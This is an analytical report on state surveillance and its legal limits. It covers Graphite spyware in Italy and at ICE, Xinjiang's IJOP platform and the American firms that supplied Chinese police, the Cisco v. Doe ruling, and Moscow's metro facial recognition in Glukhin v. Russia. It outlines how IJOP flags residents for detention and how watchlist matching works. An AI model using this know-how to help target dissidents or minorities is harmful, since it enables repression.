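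The committee's search was close to the direct access that Ní Aoláin wanted overseers to have, and it is better evidence than a minister's denial. But Italian logs cannot show what Paragon's other customers did, and only the company or those customers could provide that information. COPASIR continued to work on the affair after June 2025, according to its *Relazione sull'attività svolta dal 1° gennaio al 31 dicembre 2025* (2026).

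### ICE's contract and its answers to Congress

ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary in September 2024, without inviting other bids. Within weeks, the Biden administration issued a stop-work order to check whether the deal complied with an executive order on spyware. In December, AE Industrial Partners, an American private equity firm, bought Paragon and then merged it with REDLattice, a US cybersecurity company. ICE reactivated the contract in August 2025, two months after COPASIR's report.

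In October 2025, three House Democrats asked about the contract, including whom ICE could target and on what legal basis (Lee, Brown and Ansari, 2025). Todd Lyons, then the acting head of ICE, replied six months later that he had approved the purchase and use of "cutting-edge technological tools" against foreign terrorist organisations, particularly fentanyl traffickers, because they exploit encrypted messaging (Lyons, 2026). On legal authority, he wrote only that any use would meet constitutional requirements and involve ICE's lawyers. He did not mention warrants, Paragon or Graphite.

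ICE closed out its Paragon contract on 20 January, ten weeks before Lyons wrote his letter, according to a federal procurement notice. NPR's *ICE acknowledges it is using powerful spyware* (2026) treated the letter as the first indication that ICE was using Graphite, a natural reading because the Democrats had asked about Graphite. In May the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, told NPR that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its new owner. It would not say whether ICE could still use Paragon's tools through a third party or had another supplier.

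The public record shows that ICE bought a Paragon product and that ICE's head approved the use of some commercial spyware, but it does not identify anyone whose phone ICE has hacked. NPR reports that ICE has used other surveillance technology extensively on American citizens who protested against ICE, so it is reasonable to fear that it will use spyware on protesters too.

The size of the contract also argues against mass surveillance. Paragon's prices are secret, but at NSO's standard European rate of $7 million for 15 phones at a time, $2 million would buy

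15 × (2 ÷ 7) ≈ 4 phones at a time

ICE could afford a larger purchase, because its 2025 budget was $28.7 billion, according to *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree* (Quintin, 2026).

Staff for Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees DHS, requested a briefing in December and January but got no substantive response. Peters followed up on 23 July 2026 with 11 requests in a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026). He asked how often ICE has used Graphite on Americans and on people inside the United States, and why in each case. He also asked which categories of people ICE may target, who else receives the data, and whether any foreign nationals can see it.

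A month earlier, Republican senators had voted down Peters's proposal to bar DHS from using such spyware on US citizens, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's press release *Peters Demands ICE Explain Purchase and Use of Powerful Spyware*. The release also says authoritarian governments have used Graphite, a claim that goes beyond the public evidence about Paragon's customers.

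### Executive Order 14093

President Biden signed the order in March 2023. Section 2 forbids a federal agency from using a commercial spyware product operationally only if the agency determines that the product poses either of two significant risks.

One is a security risk to the US government, which could arise if a foreign government had used the product to break into American officials' devices, or if the supplier misused customers' data or answered to a foreign power that spies on the United States. Paragon's sale to an American firm probably eased some of these concerns, although Smalley (2026), in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*, notes that its research and development hub is still in Israel.

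The order's other test is the risk of improper use by a foreign government or person. Evidence includes past use against activists, journalists or political figures to intimidate them or curb dissent, or sales by the same supplier to governments that engage in systematic repression. The Italian affair is clearly relevant here. But the order also requires agencies to consider whether the supplier has removed the risk, for instance by cancelling a contract. Paragon took such a step when it cut off Italy, and ICE could have cited this in the company's favour.

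Section 2 also bars an agency from asking a third party to operate spyware that the agency has found too risky. If ICE still has access to Graphite through a contractor, the same tests apply. Before using any commercial spyware, an agency must explain its decision to the president's national security adviser and normally wait seven days.

Section 3 requires an agency to review intelligence about a product, and the supplier's own safeguards, before buying it. Section 4 requires reports to the national security adviser, and Peters has asked for ICE's. Section 5 lets an agency head waive the prohibition for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances. ICE has not said it needed a waiver. Lyons instead certified that "the specific tool" posed no significant risk of either kind.

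The order's biggest gap is that its second test covers only abuse by foreigners. If an American agency planned to spy on American protesters, the Constitution and the surveillance statutes would apply, but the plan alone would not make the spyware forbidden under the order. The agency that wants the spyware also judges its risks, and the order gives victims no right to sue. The House Democrats called ICE's compliance "feigned", according to CyberScoop. They have no proof, but ICE has not released the analysis that would address the accusation.

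The order delayed the contract for about ten months, which is more than most spyware rules have achieved. It also gives suppliers that want American business a reason to drop abusive customers. President Trump has not publicly revoked it, and both Lyons and Peters treated it as binding in 2026. However, a president can revoke an executive order unilaterally, and an administration that keeps one can interpret its limits loosely.

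### Cartels, domestic terrorism and who can be targeted

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered officials to begin designating drug cartels as foreign terrorist organisations. The State Department listed eight groups in February, six of them Mexican. The administration argues that cartel violence and fentanyl deaths make the cartels a national security threat that ordinary policing has failed to contain.

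The label changes surveillance of the traffickers themselves less than it might seem, because the federal wiretap law, known as Title III, already let investigators intercept messages in drug cases. Before approving a wiretap, a judge must find probable cause that the target is committing a listed crime, and that ordinary methods have failed or would probably fail. Reading messages already stored on a phone generally requires a search warrant.

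The label matters more for people around the cartels. It is a serious crime to knowingly give a listed organisation "material support", which includes money, transport and lodging, and Title III also allows interception for this crime. A trafficker's driver was probably already a suspect, but a shopkeeper who pays protection money, or a migrant who pays a smuggler linked to a cartel, might now become one.

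ICE's stated purpose is also less clear than Lyons's letter suggests. 404 Media reports that Paragon's contract papers describe the mission as enforcing "immigration and customs laws". When NPR asked about spyware in May, DHS replied that ICE was using "all lawful tools" to remove criminal immigrants. These statements do not limit the use of spyware to cartels, though they also do not prove that ICE uses it in deportation cases.

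Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, on domestic political violence, in September 2025, two weeks after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The memorandum also cites attacks on immigration officers. It directs the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which include ICE investigators, to investigate organised political violence and the people who fund it. The administration argues that such attacks have organisers and donors whom the police should find before the next attack.

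Critics object mainly to how the memorandum describes the threat. The common threads it lists include "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity", which are lawful opinions, along with extremism on migration, race and gender. It also lists trespass and civil disorder among the politically motivated acts that investigators should prioritise. The statutory definition of domestic terrorism is much narrower and requires acts dangerous to human life.

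The memorandum does not mention spyware or create new surveillance powers. Domestic terrorism is not itself a federal crime, so investigators still need evidence of another offence before a judge can approve a wiretap. But rioting is one of the offences for which Title III allows wiretaps, and the memorandum encourages investigators to look for such offences among people with particular political views.

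Lyons's letter mentions only foreign terrorist organisations, but that limit does not exclude every American protester. In November 2025 the State Department designated four European groups as foreign terrorist organisations, linking them to the far-left antifa movement. An American suspected of helping one of them would fall within ICE's stated purpose. No public evidence shows that ICE has used spyware in such a case.

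Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told NPR that Lyons had not ruled out using an administrative subpoena, which ICE can issue without a judge, to deploy the spyware against protesters. A subpoena demands records from whoever holds them, so it would be a very weak legal basis for hacking a phone. But the targets might never learn of the hacking, in which case they could not challenge it. ICE could rule this out by stating that it always gets a warrant before using the spyware.

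### Promises between governments

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to get governments, companies and campaigners to agree on limits to commercial hacking tools. Its code of practice for states followed in April 2025. The code asks governments to do the following:

- use such tools lawfully, and only where necessary and proportionate
- put their use under independent oversight
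- vet suppliers, and use public contracts to reward responsible ones
- control exports
- support victims and give them ways to seek redress

These requests are sensible and cover the domestic abuse that Executive Order 14093 leaves out. Twenty-one states, including Italy and Greece, backed the code at first, and the United States soon said it would join. Israel, where NSO and Paragon's developers are based, was not among the first signatories. The code is voluntary and has no inspectors or penalties, so a government that breaks it risks only embarrassment.

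Canada's record with an earlier pledge suggests that this one may change little. In 2023, Canada signed an American-led statement against the misuse of spyware. Two years later, the Citizen Lab found that Canada still had no procurement rule like the American one, although several police forces in Ontario had acquired spyware or sought permission to use it. The researchers also found signs that the Ontario Provincial Police might be a Paragon customer.

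The European Parliament made more specific demands in June 2023, after its inquiry into Pegasus. It wanted governments to notify people who had been under surveillance and to give independent bodies the data they need to investigate. Saskia Bricmont, who sat on the inquiry committee, told Rijtano that "nothing has been done".

The European Media Freedom Act, which took effect in August 2025, allows spyware to be used against journalists only to investigate certain serious crimes, and normally requires a judge or another independent authority to approve it first. Unlike the Pall Mall code, the Act is binding EU law. Cancellato was targeted before it took effect, and it will help journalists targeted later only if someone can find out which agency was responsible.

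## Xinjiang's police data platform and its foreign suppliers

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is the main police surveillance system in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China. It combines personal data on residents and flags people for investigation. Officials have used it to help decide whom to send to "political education" camps, which by credible estimates held up to one million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The police got the IJOP from a Chinese state-owned company, whereas Italy bought Graphite from a foreign company that could end the contract. Foreign governments could therefore restrict only the parts and know-how for the IJOP that came from abroad.

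### A campaign against terrorism

The campaign followed several deadly attacks. In October 2013, three people drove a car into a crowd by Tiananmen Square in Beijing, killing two bystanders. In March 2014, attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming. Two months later, attackers with cars and explosives killed 39 people at a market in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. A militant group, the Turkistan Islamic Party, claimed attacks in Beijing and Urumqi. But Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cautions that nobody outside the government can tell how much of the violence in Xinjiang involved foreign groups and how much grew out of local grievances.

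The government launched its "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism" in May 2014, and greatly expanded it after Chen Quanguo became Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary in 2016. In March 2016 China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, announced a government contract for a program meant to predict terrorism by compiling data on citizens' everyday behaviour and flagging unusual activity. A CETC subsidiary supplied IJOP, so the platform fits the description of a counter-terrorism tool. However, Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that officials can punish people for wearing a veil in public or an "abnormal" beard.

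### How a flag leads to detention

Officials in Xinjiang use a phone app to exchange information with IJOP. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to take its code apart. Together with the group's other research, the code shows how the process works:

1. Sensors and officials collect data. Cameras and checkpoints record people's movements, and other devices pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones. More data come from electricity meters, petrol stations and parcel deliveries. Officials who visit people at home record details such as height, blood type and political affiliation. The system links everything to the person's national identity number.
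2. The system flags an irregularity. Many of the rules appear to be simple. If the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, for example, the system calls for an investigation.
3. An officer receives an "investigative mission" on the app. If a household has used a lot of electricity, the officer picks an explanation from a menu that includes "renovation" and "no explanation". In other missions the officer must search a phone or record someone's relatives, bank account and messaging accounts.
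4. The officer enters whether the person seems suspicious and whether the police should investigate further.
5. Officials weigh this together with other information and decide whether to detain the person. Prosecutors and courts do not appear to take part, and the person has no right to a lawyer or a hearing.

The system also restricts people who are not in a camp. When a checkpoint recognises a flagged person, the officer may see an instruction to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately. A man who had spent several weeks in a police detention centre told Human Rights Watch that he set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall, and that an officer advised him to stay at home.

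The app lists 36 types of people who need special attention, including unofficial imams, people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", and people who avoid their neighbours, seldom use the front door, or have given up their smartphones. It also flags 51 internet tools as suspicious, among them WhatsApp and Viber. A few entries are plausible leads, such as knowing how to make explosives, but Human Rights Watch found that many, and perhaps most, of the flagged behaviours had no clear relationship to terrorism.

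The researchers had no password and did not connect to IJOP's servers. Their copy of the app, from November 2017, therefore shows what officers were supposed to do, but not how often they did it or how the central system processed the data. The rules the researchers could see were much less sophisticated than officials had claimed. A government evidently does not need advanced AI to detain people on this scale if it has enough officials to check the people the system flags, and Xinjiang had sent out 200,000 officials to visit and monitor residents.

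In one week of June 2017, IJOP flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to a classified bulletin that ICIJ published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention, so about two-thirds of the people flagged that week were detained.

### The Aksu list

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked spreadsheet, "List of IJOP Trainees", that gives the reasons for individual detentions. The file names more than 2,000 people whom officials in Aksu prefecture detained between mid-2016 and late 2018. Its source is anonymous, but there is fairly strong evidence that it is genuine. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 immediate family members on the list, and two of its identity numbers matched an official court blacklist.

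Researchers also called a foreign phone number on the list. It belonged to the sister of a woman they call Ms. T, whom IJOP had flagged for "links to sensitive countries". The entry recorded four calls from that number in March 2017, down to the second. The sister said police questioned Ms. T about her around the time of the detention.

Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions. Even in those cases they did not allege that anyone had committed, plotted or supported violence. About one in five of this group had supposedly downloaded or shared extremist material, while the rest were relatives of someone accused of doing so or of someone detained for terrorism or extremism. The number detained for their own downloads or sharing was therefore roughly

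2,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 40 people

or 2% of the list. The list covers only part of one prefecture, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

Plotters are so rare that even an accurate search for them would mostly flag innocent people, but better software would not have fixed what went wrong in Xinjiang. An official who had helped operate IJOP told Human Rights Watch that the first arrests were of people who spread terrorist videos, funded a militant group or took part in riots. Then the authorities set quotas, and officers began to arrest drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, accusing them of extremism. The quotas filled the camps with people whom nobody seriously suspected. Later the officers grew tired and stopped checking properly. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would suggest an innocent explanation and record it once the villager agreed, which may have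 kept some people out of the camps.

The Chinese government rejects this account. It says it arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang between 2014 and March 2019, and that its systems find criminals "with precision". It describes the camps as vocational training centres meant to stamp out terrorism, according to the Oudtshoorn Courant's *Big data turbocharged repression in China's Xinjiang* (2020). In August 2019 the government said that Xinjiang had gone nearly three years without a terrorist attack. That may well be true, since detaining up to a million people would probably catch or deter some would-be attackers. But the lack of attacks does not show that IJOP can tell attackers from anyone else, and the Aksu list is strong evidence that officials were not using it mainly to find attackers.

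The authorities have also used IJOP to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose Uyghurs for transfer to factories in other parts of China. In January 2020 CETC had a contract worth nearly $43 million to build an IJOP system in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims.

### IBM, Huadi and the Golden Shield

American companies were helping to build Chinese police systems long before IJOP. In about 2000, China's Ministry of Public Security began the Golden Shield, a project to connect police databases across the country and give commanders a single view of the information. The Associated Press (2025) found that IBM had worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, to design the main policing system. It based this finding on thousands of pages of classified government blueprints, which a whistleblower took out of China and the news agency verified.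 The authorities wanted to use the system to censor the internet and crack down on alleged terrorists, the Falun Gong religious movement and villagers they considered troublesome.

The investigation concludes that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. It draws on tens of thousands of leaked emails and other documents, thousands of procurement records, and interviews with more than 100 people. Some of the companies knew what their customers wanted. Marketing material from IBM, Dell, Cisco and Seagate used Communist Party phrases such as "stability maintenance", a euphemism for social control. In 2019 Dell and a Chinese surveillance company promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition".

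Police use these systems on people with no link to terrorism. The Yang family, farmers in eastern China, have tried about 20 times in recent years to go to Beijing to complain that local officials are seizing their land. Masked men grab them, often before they have set off.

IBM and the other companies that responded said they had fully complied with the law, including export controls. This is probably true of most of the sales. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress suspended export licences to China for crime control and detection equipment. Officials applied the suspension to specialised products such as fingerprint analysers and restraints, but ordinary servers, databases and network switches generally needed no licence, even if the police were buying them. The United States had no equivalent of the EU's catch-all clause for repression. Four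 lawyers told the Associated Press that such sales may have violated at least the spirit of American export law. The companies denied this.

Export rules were even less suited to controlling know-how. Landasoft, a Chinese company, had sold IBM's i2 program, which maps connections between people, and later built similar software for police in Xinjiang. IBM says it ended the relationship in 2014 and has barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. If so, IBM acted before the mass detentions began, but Landasoft could still use what it had learned as IBM's partner.

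Thermo Fisher Scientific, an American biotechnology company, supplied DNA sequencers to Xinjiang's police while they were preparing to process samples from millions of residents. In February 2019 it announced that it would stop selling and servicing such equipment in the region. Until August 2025, however, it advertised DNA kits to Chinese police on its website as suited to "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans". It removed the text after reporters asked about it. Ending sales to one region does little if the supplier keeps selling to police in the rest of the country for the same purpose.

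### *Cisco v. Doe*

In 2011, members of Falun Gong, which China banned in 1999, sued Cisco, an American maker of network equipment and a supplier of the Golden Shield, for damages. They alleged that Cisco had designed customised software in California that Chinese police used to find Falun Gong members. *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Scheffer, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs' account. They said that officers referred to information from the Golden Shield while beating one woman with an electric baton, and brought up another plaintiff's emails and anonymous website while torturing him.

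Cisco denied tailoring anything for repression and said it sold China the same equipment it sold everywhere else. The plaintiffs' best-known evidence is a 2002 Cisco presentation that listed combating the "evil religion" of Falun Gong among the project's goals. Cisco said the slide only repeated the Chinese government's aims. The presentation suggests that someone at Cisco knew what the police wanted, but it does not prove that engineers built a feature for that purpose, and no court ever held a trial on the question.

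A federal court in California dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit revived most of it in 2023. The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law. In 2004 the Supreme Court had named three wrongs that such suits could cover: piracy, violating a safe conduct and infringing an ambassador's rights. It had also left judges some room to recognise others. One of the Falun Gong members also brought a claim against two of Cisco's executives under a 1991 law, the Torture Victim Protection Act. The US government asked the justices to rule for Cisco, according to Law360's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Doe I, et al.*

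On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Cisco. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that judges may no longer add to the three historical wrongs, so nobody can sue under the 1789 law for aiding torture. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning that Congress is better placed than judges to weigh the effects on foreign policy, and that the Court had found no new claim that passed its own test since 2004. The justices also held that the 1991 act covers a person who "subjects" someone to torture but not one who helps.

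Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling the 2004 decision without admitting it. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined her on the 1789 law but sided with the majority on the 1991 act, making the vote on that act eight to one. The majority reasonably argues that Congress should decide such an important question. But pointing to "the political branches" does not fill the gap the decision leaves, because export officials had let the technology go to China and have no power to compensate people whom the police tortured.

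Scheffer, who had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, says the ruling "effectively cleared the way" for American companies to help repressive governments. This is somewhat overstated, because the old law was already a weak deterrent. By his own figures, only 52 of the 300 suits filed under it by 2022 had succeeded. However, White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) points out that the threat of a suit could still produce a settlement worth millions of dollars. Companies now have less reason to settle.

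Some routes remain open:

- Victims can try state courts, under ordinary laws on injury, though they may struggle to show that an American state's law applies to torture in China.
- Foreign courts can act. In 2021 French judges charged Amesys, which had sold internet surveillance equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, with complicity in torture.
- The US government can still prosecute or fine a company that breaks export controls or sanctions.
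- Congress can amend either law to cover suppliers.

The ruling also affects cases unrelated to surveillance. In July, the military contractor CACI cited it in an attempt to escape a jury verdict that found the company liable over the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq (CACI, 2026).

### The October 2019 listings

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List for their part in the repression in Xinjiang. Twenty were government bodies, mainly the regional police bureau and 18 local ones. The other eight were companies, and Human Rights Watch had linked at least two of them to IJOP. Hikvision, a camera maker partly owned by CETC, won a 2017 contract to supply equipment for the platform, and the platform's app used Megvii's Face++ software to compare faces.

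After the listing, the police bureaux needed a licence to receive even an American hard drive. The listing also restricted Hikvision's supply of American parts, but it did not limit how many of its cameras Chinese police could buy.

*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, examines government procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It finds that police are the main buyers of surveillance equipment and that Uniview, which the United States listed in December 2024, and Hikvision remain among the main manufacturers. Most contracts go to Chinese distributors, especially the three largest telecommunications companies, rather than to the manufacturers.

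*How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports about 134,000 records from Xinjiang, including those from the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary body that governs part of the region. All date from September 2020 or later, so they show what officials bought after the listings but not whether officials would have bought more without the listings.

Foreign products still appear in the region. C4ADS (2026) found references to American and Taiwanese technology in government documents from 2024 and 2025 about data centres in Xinjiang. Recorded Future's *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* reports that police bodies there appear to have bought at least 481 Seagate and Western Digital hard drives in early to mid-2022, some made specially for surveillance. That is a tiny number for a region of about 25 million people, but it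 suggests that listing the police did not keep out even well-known American brands.

These products could have reached the police in several ways, not all of them illegal:

- Police may be using equipment from before October 2019. Contracts to maintain old IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products are still common across China, often with other companies doing the work.
- A distributor may buy the goods for general sale and later supply the police. The resale may need an American licence, but the manufacturer may not know of it, and American officials have little ability to investigate inside China.
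- A Chinese manufacturer may put a foreign chip in its own product. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) describes one example, though a chip found in a camera does not show when Hikvision bought it.
- The product may fall outside American rules altogether, because a factory in another country made it with little or no controlled American content.

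The United States could narrow that last gap. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. The sales needed one because a special rule for Huawei covered foreign-made products made with certain American technology. The October 2019 listings carried no such rule. Applying one to the police bureaux would cover more products, but officials would still have to find out which distributors were supplying the bureaux.

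Companies from other countries can also supply what American companies are not allowed to. A subsidiary of the French company Thales received more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for fingerprint and palm-print systems for the Hong Kong police, according to Tatlow and Feng. By then the authorities were using a sweeping national security law against the city's democracy movement.

The listings had some effect, though it is hard to separate from that of the bad publicity. The flow of American technology to Chinese police slowed considerably from 2019, after public outrage and sanctions over Xinjiang. But the listings came about three years after the mass detentions began, when China already had large surveillance companies of its own. Kondi argues that controls aimed only at named manufacturers become less effective as China's surveillance industry grows, and wants measures against distributors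 and users too. This is sensible, although the 2019 experience with the police bureaux suggests that naming the user is not enough if the goods pass through several intermediaries first.

### Protest and facial recognition

China's surveillance industry grew partly because police bought facial recognition in response to unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. It identifies 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition products and 28,023 contracts between these companies and public security agencies.

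The study tests whether unrest in a prefecture (a district roughly the size of a large county, or larger) leads its police to buy more of this technology in the next quarter. In simplified form, the model is

purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between prefectures, such as a rich city's tendency to buy more of everything, and the quarter effect removes national trends. Purchases and unrest are both measured in standard deviations, which reflect how much each normally varies. The estimate of β is about 0.20, so a rise of one standard deviation in unrest goes with a rise of about 0.20 standard deviations in purchases.

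Some other factor, such as rapid economic change, might lead a prefecture both to have more protests and to buy more technology. The researchers used weather to address this problem. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a local protest takes place, but it is unlikely to influence a police department's technology budget in any other way. When the researchers counted only the unrest they could predict from the weather, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. This result makes it much more likely that the unrest caused the purchases.

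It was harder to find out whether the technology works, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore asked whether weather that favours protest produces less unrest in places that already own more facial recognition. In an average prefecture, one unit of such weather raised unrest by 0.918 units. Where the police's past purchases were one unit above average, the effect was 0.227 units smaller, a reduction of

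0.227 ÷ 0.918 ≈ 25%

The reduction was more than half where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which suggests that the reduction came from police use.

This second result is less certain than the first. The margin of error on the 25% estimate runs from almost nothing to about half, and police departments that bought a lot of facial recognition may have differed in other ways that also discouraged protest. The main analysis also leaves out provincial government contracts, which account for almost 40% of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so it is weaker evidence about that region than about the rest of China. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

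Still, the first result is good evidence that Chinese police buy facial recognition partly to control dissent, whatever they say about terrorism. The purchases also helped the sellers. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest were producing about 49% more software products two years later, including products for commercial customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Foreign export controls can slow an industry like this by withholding parts, especially advanced chips, but its home market gives it the money and data to develop products for police abroad.

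## Moscow's facial recognition cameras

Moscow's police use facial recognition to detain critics of the government on their way to protests, often as they pass through metro gates. The city introduced the cameras to fight crime and protect passengers. The main suppliers were domestic, as in Xinjiang, but until 2022 an international court could rule on how Russian police used the system.

### A network for public safety

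Suicide bombers killed 40 people on the Moscow metro in March 2010, and another bomber killed 15 on the St Petersburg metro in April 2017. Two days after the second attack, the Russian government issued a decree on transport security, which it had presumably already been drafting. The decree requires high-security metro stations to have video systems that can identify "target persons", and gives the police and the Federal Security Service access to the data. Russian law sets no limits on who may be a target, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023).

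In September 2017 Moscow had about 160,000 cameras, but only some 3,000 used live facial recognition, which checks faces as people pass. The city added such cameras to the metro in spring 2018, shortly before the football World Cup. By September 2020 all of its roughly 175,000 cameras had the technology, and by 2022 there were more than 220,000.

### From a camera image to a police alert

A live system in a metro station typically works as follows:

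1. A camera photographs a passenger at the gate.
2. Software finds the face and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes it.
3. The software compares the template with those of everyone on a watchlist and scores how similar they are.
4. If a score passes a set threshold, the system alerts officers nearby, who stop the passenger and check their papers.

To use the system against protesters, the police only had to add them to the watchlist. They already had the photographs, from passports and social networks.

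Adding names creates little extra work. The software compares every passenger with every listed face, so

false alerts per day = passengers × names on the list × rate of false matches

Suppose that 5 million people pass the gates each day and that the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in 100 million. Adding 500 protesters would then produce

5,000,000 × 500 ÷ 100,000,000 = 25

more false alerts a day, spread over more than 250 stations. These figures are only illustrative, but a police force could easily check 25 more people.

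The police can also try to identify an unknown person in a picture of a protest by comparing the face with stored passport photographs, which does not require a watchlist.

### Court cases and preventive detentions

The most detailed evidence comes from a Reuters investigation, *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of US tech* (Masri, March 2023). Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Moscow court cases and found that cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police made most of those arrests in 2021, after anti-government demonstrations.

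Court files rarely show how officers recognised a face. Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* says that most of the cases involving surveillance relied on footage from the city's cameras, but that only "several" mention a facial recognition algorithm. *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters*, a report by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, argues that the authorities hide their use of the technology. In 2018, when few cameras had facial recognition, OVD-Info counted 219 arrests made after protests rather than during them, so the police could make some such arrests without it. These arrests became common only in 2020.

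After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police began detaining people before they could protest. OVD-Info counted at least 141 such detentions that year, many on public holidays or after the announcement of a military draft. Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, stood alone in a Moscow square with a poster calling for peace. A little over a week later, officers stopped him in the metro on his way to an anti-war protest. They said the facial recognition system had flagged him for his activism. They released him after a few hours, then detained him again on his way home.

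Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro. All but one said they understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them. The police held them for between 10 minutes and 18 hours and charged none of them, but at least 12 signed a promise not to protest or an acknowledgement that they had been warned. Officers usually arrived within seconds or minutes, and one man saw about ten photographs of himself on an officer's device, apparently from metro cameras on different days. This suggests that the cameras did identify people, though officers might have exaggerated what the cameras could do to frighten those they stopped.

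Some of the other evidence is weaker. Luba Krutenko, an architect, found police waiting outside her train carriage when she returned from a holiday. Russian long-distance tickets carry the passenger's name and carriage number, so the police may have found her without a camera. But three days later, officers stopped her just inside a metro station and said the camera at the gate had recognised her. At the police station, an officer told her the police had a list of people they wanted to keep away from that day's anti-war protest.

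### *Glukhin v. Russia*

On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The metro police's anti-extremism unit found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. His name did not appear with them, but the unit had his name and address within two days. Officers arrested him in a metro station a week after the protest and, he says, told him that the cameras had identified him.

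A Moscow court fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object". The offence was not a crime under Russian law, yet the unit said it was combating extremism when it asked the metro for more footage.

Glukhin took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which first had to decide whether the police had used facial recognition at all. Russian law did not require them to record its use, so they could have defeated the complaint by keeping no record if the court had required one as proof. The judges instead inferred that the police had used it, because nothing else explained how they had found Glukhin so quickly and the government did not deny it when asked directly.

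In July 2023 the court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to freedom of expression and respect for private life. It found the first violation because his protest was peaceful and disrupted nothing, and because the Russian courts had considered only the need to punish a breach of the rules.

On privacy, the judges accepted that the police had some legal basis but strongly doubted that Russian law contained enough safeguards. They decided the case on whether the surveillance was "necessary in a democratic society". They held that live facial recognition requires the strongest justification, and that information about someone's part in a peaceful protest deserves extra protection because it reveals political opinions. They found that using such an intrusive tool over a minor offence met no "pressing social need".

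The ruling does not ban facial recognition, even at protests. The court said that fighting terrorism and organised crime depends heavily on modern methods of identification, and it ruled only on Glukhin's case. Because its reasoning relied partly on how minor the offence was, a government might try to get round the ruling by making protest a serious crime. Since 2022, for example, Russians have risked prison for "discrediting" the army. But the judges also gave weight to the fact that the protest was peaceful, so reclassifying the offence should not be enough.

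The court awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs, but it has no means of collecting the money. Russia stopped communicating with the court about the case in March 2022, the same month it was expelled from the Council of Europe, the court's parent organisation. Under a Russian law passed that June, the state will not carry out the court's judgments that took effect after 15 March 2022. The Council usually relies on pressure from other members, with expulsion as the last resort, and it had already expelled Russia. The court can still hear complaints about events before 16 September 2022, when Russia stopped being bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, but not about police stops in the metro since then.

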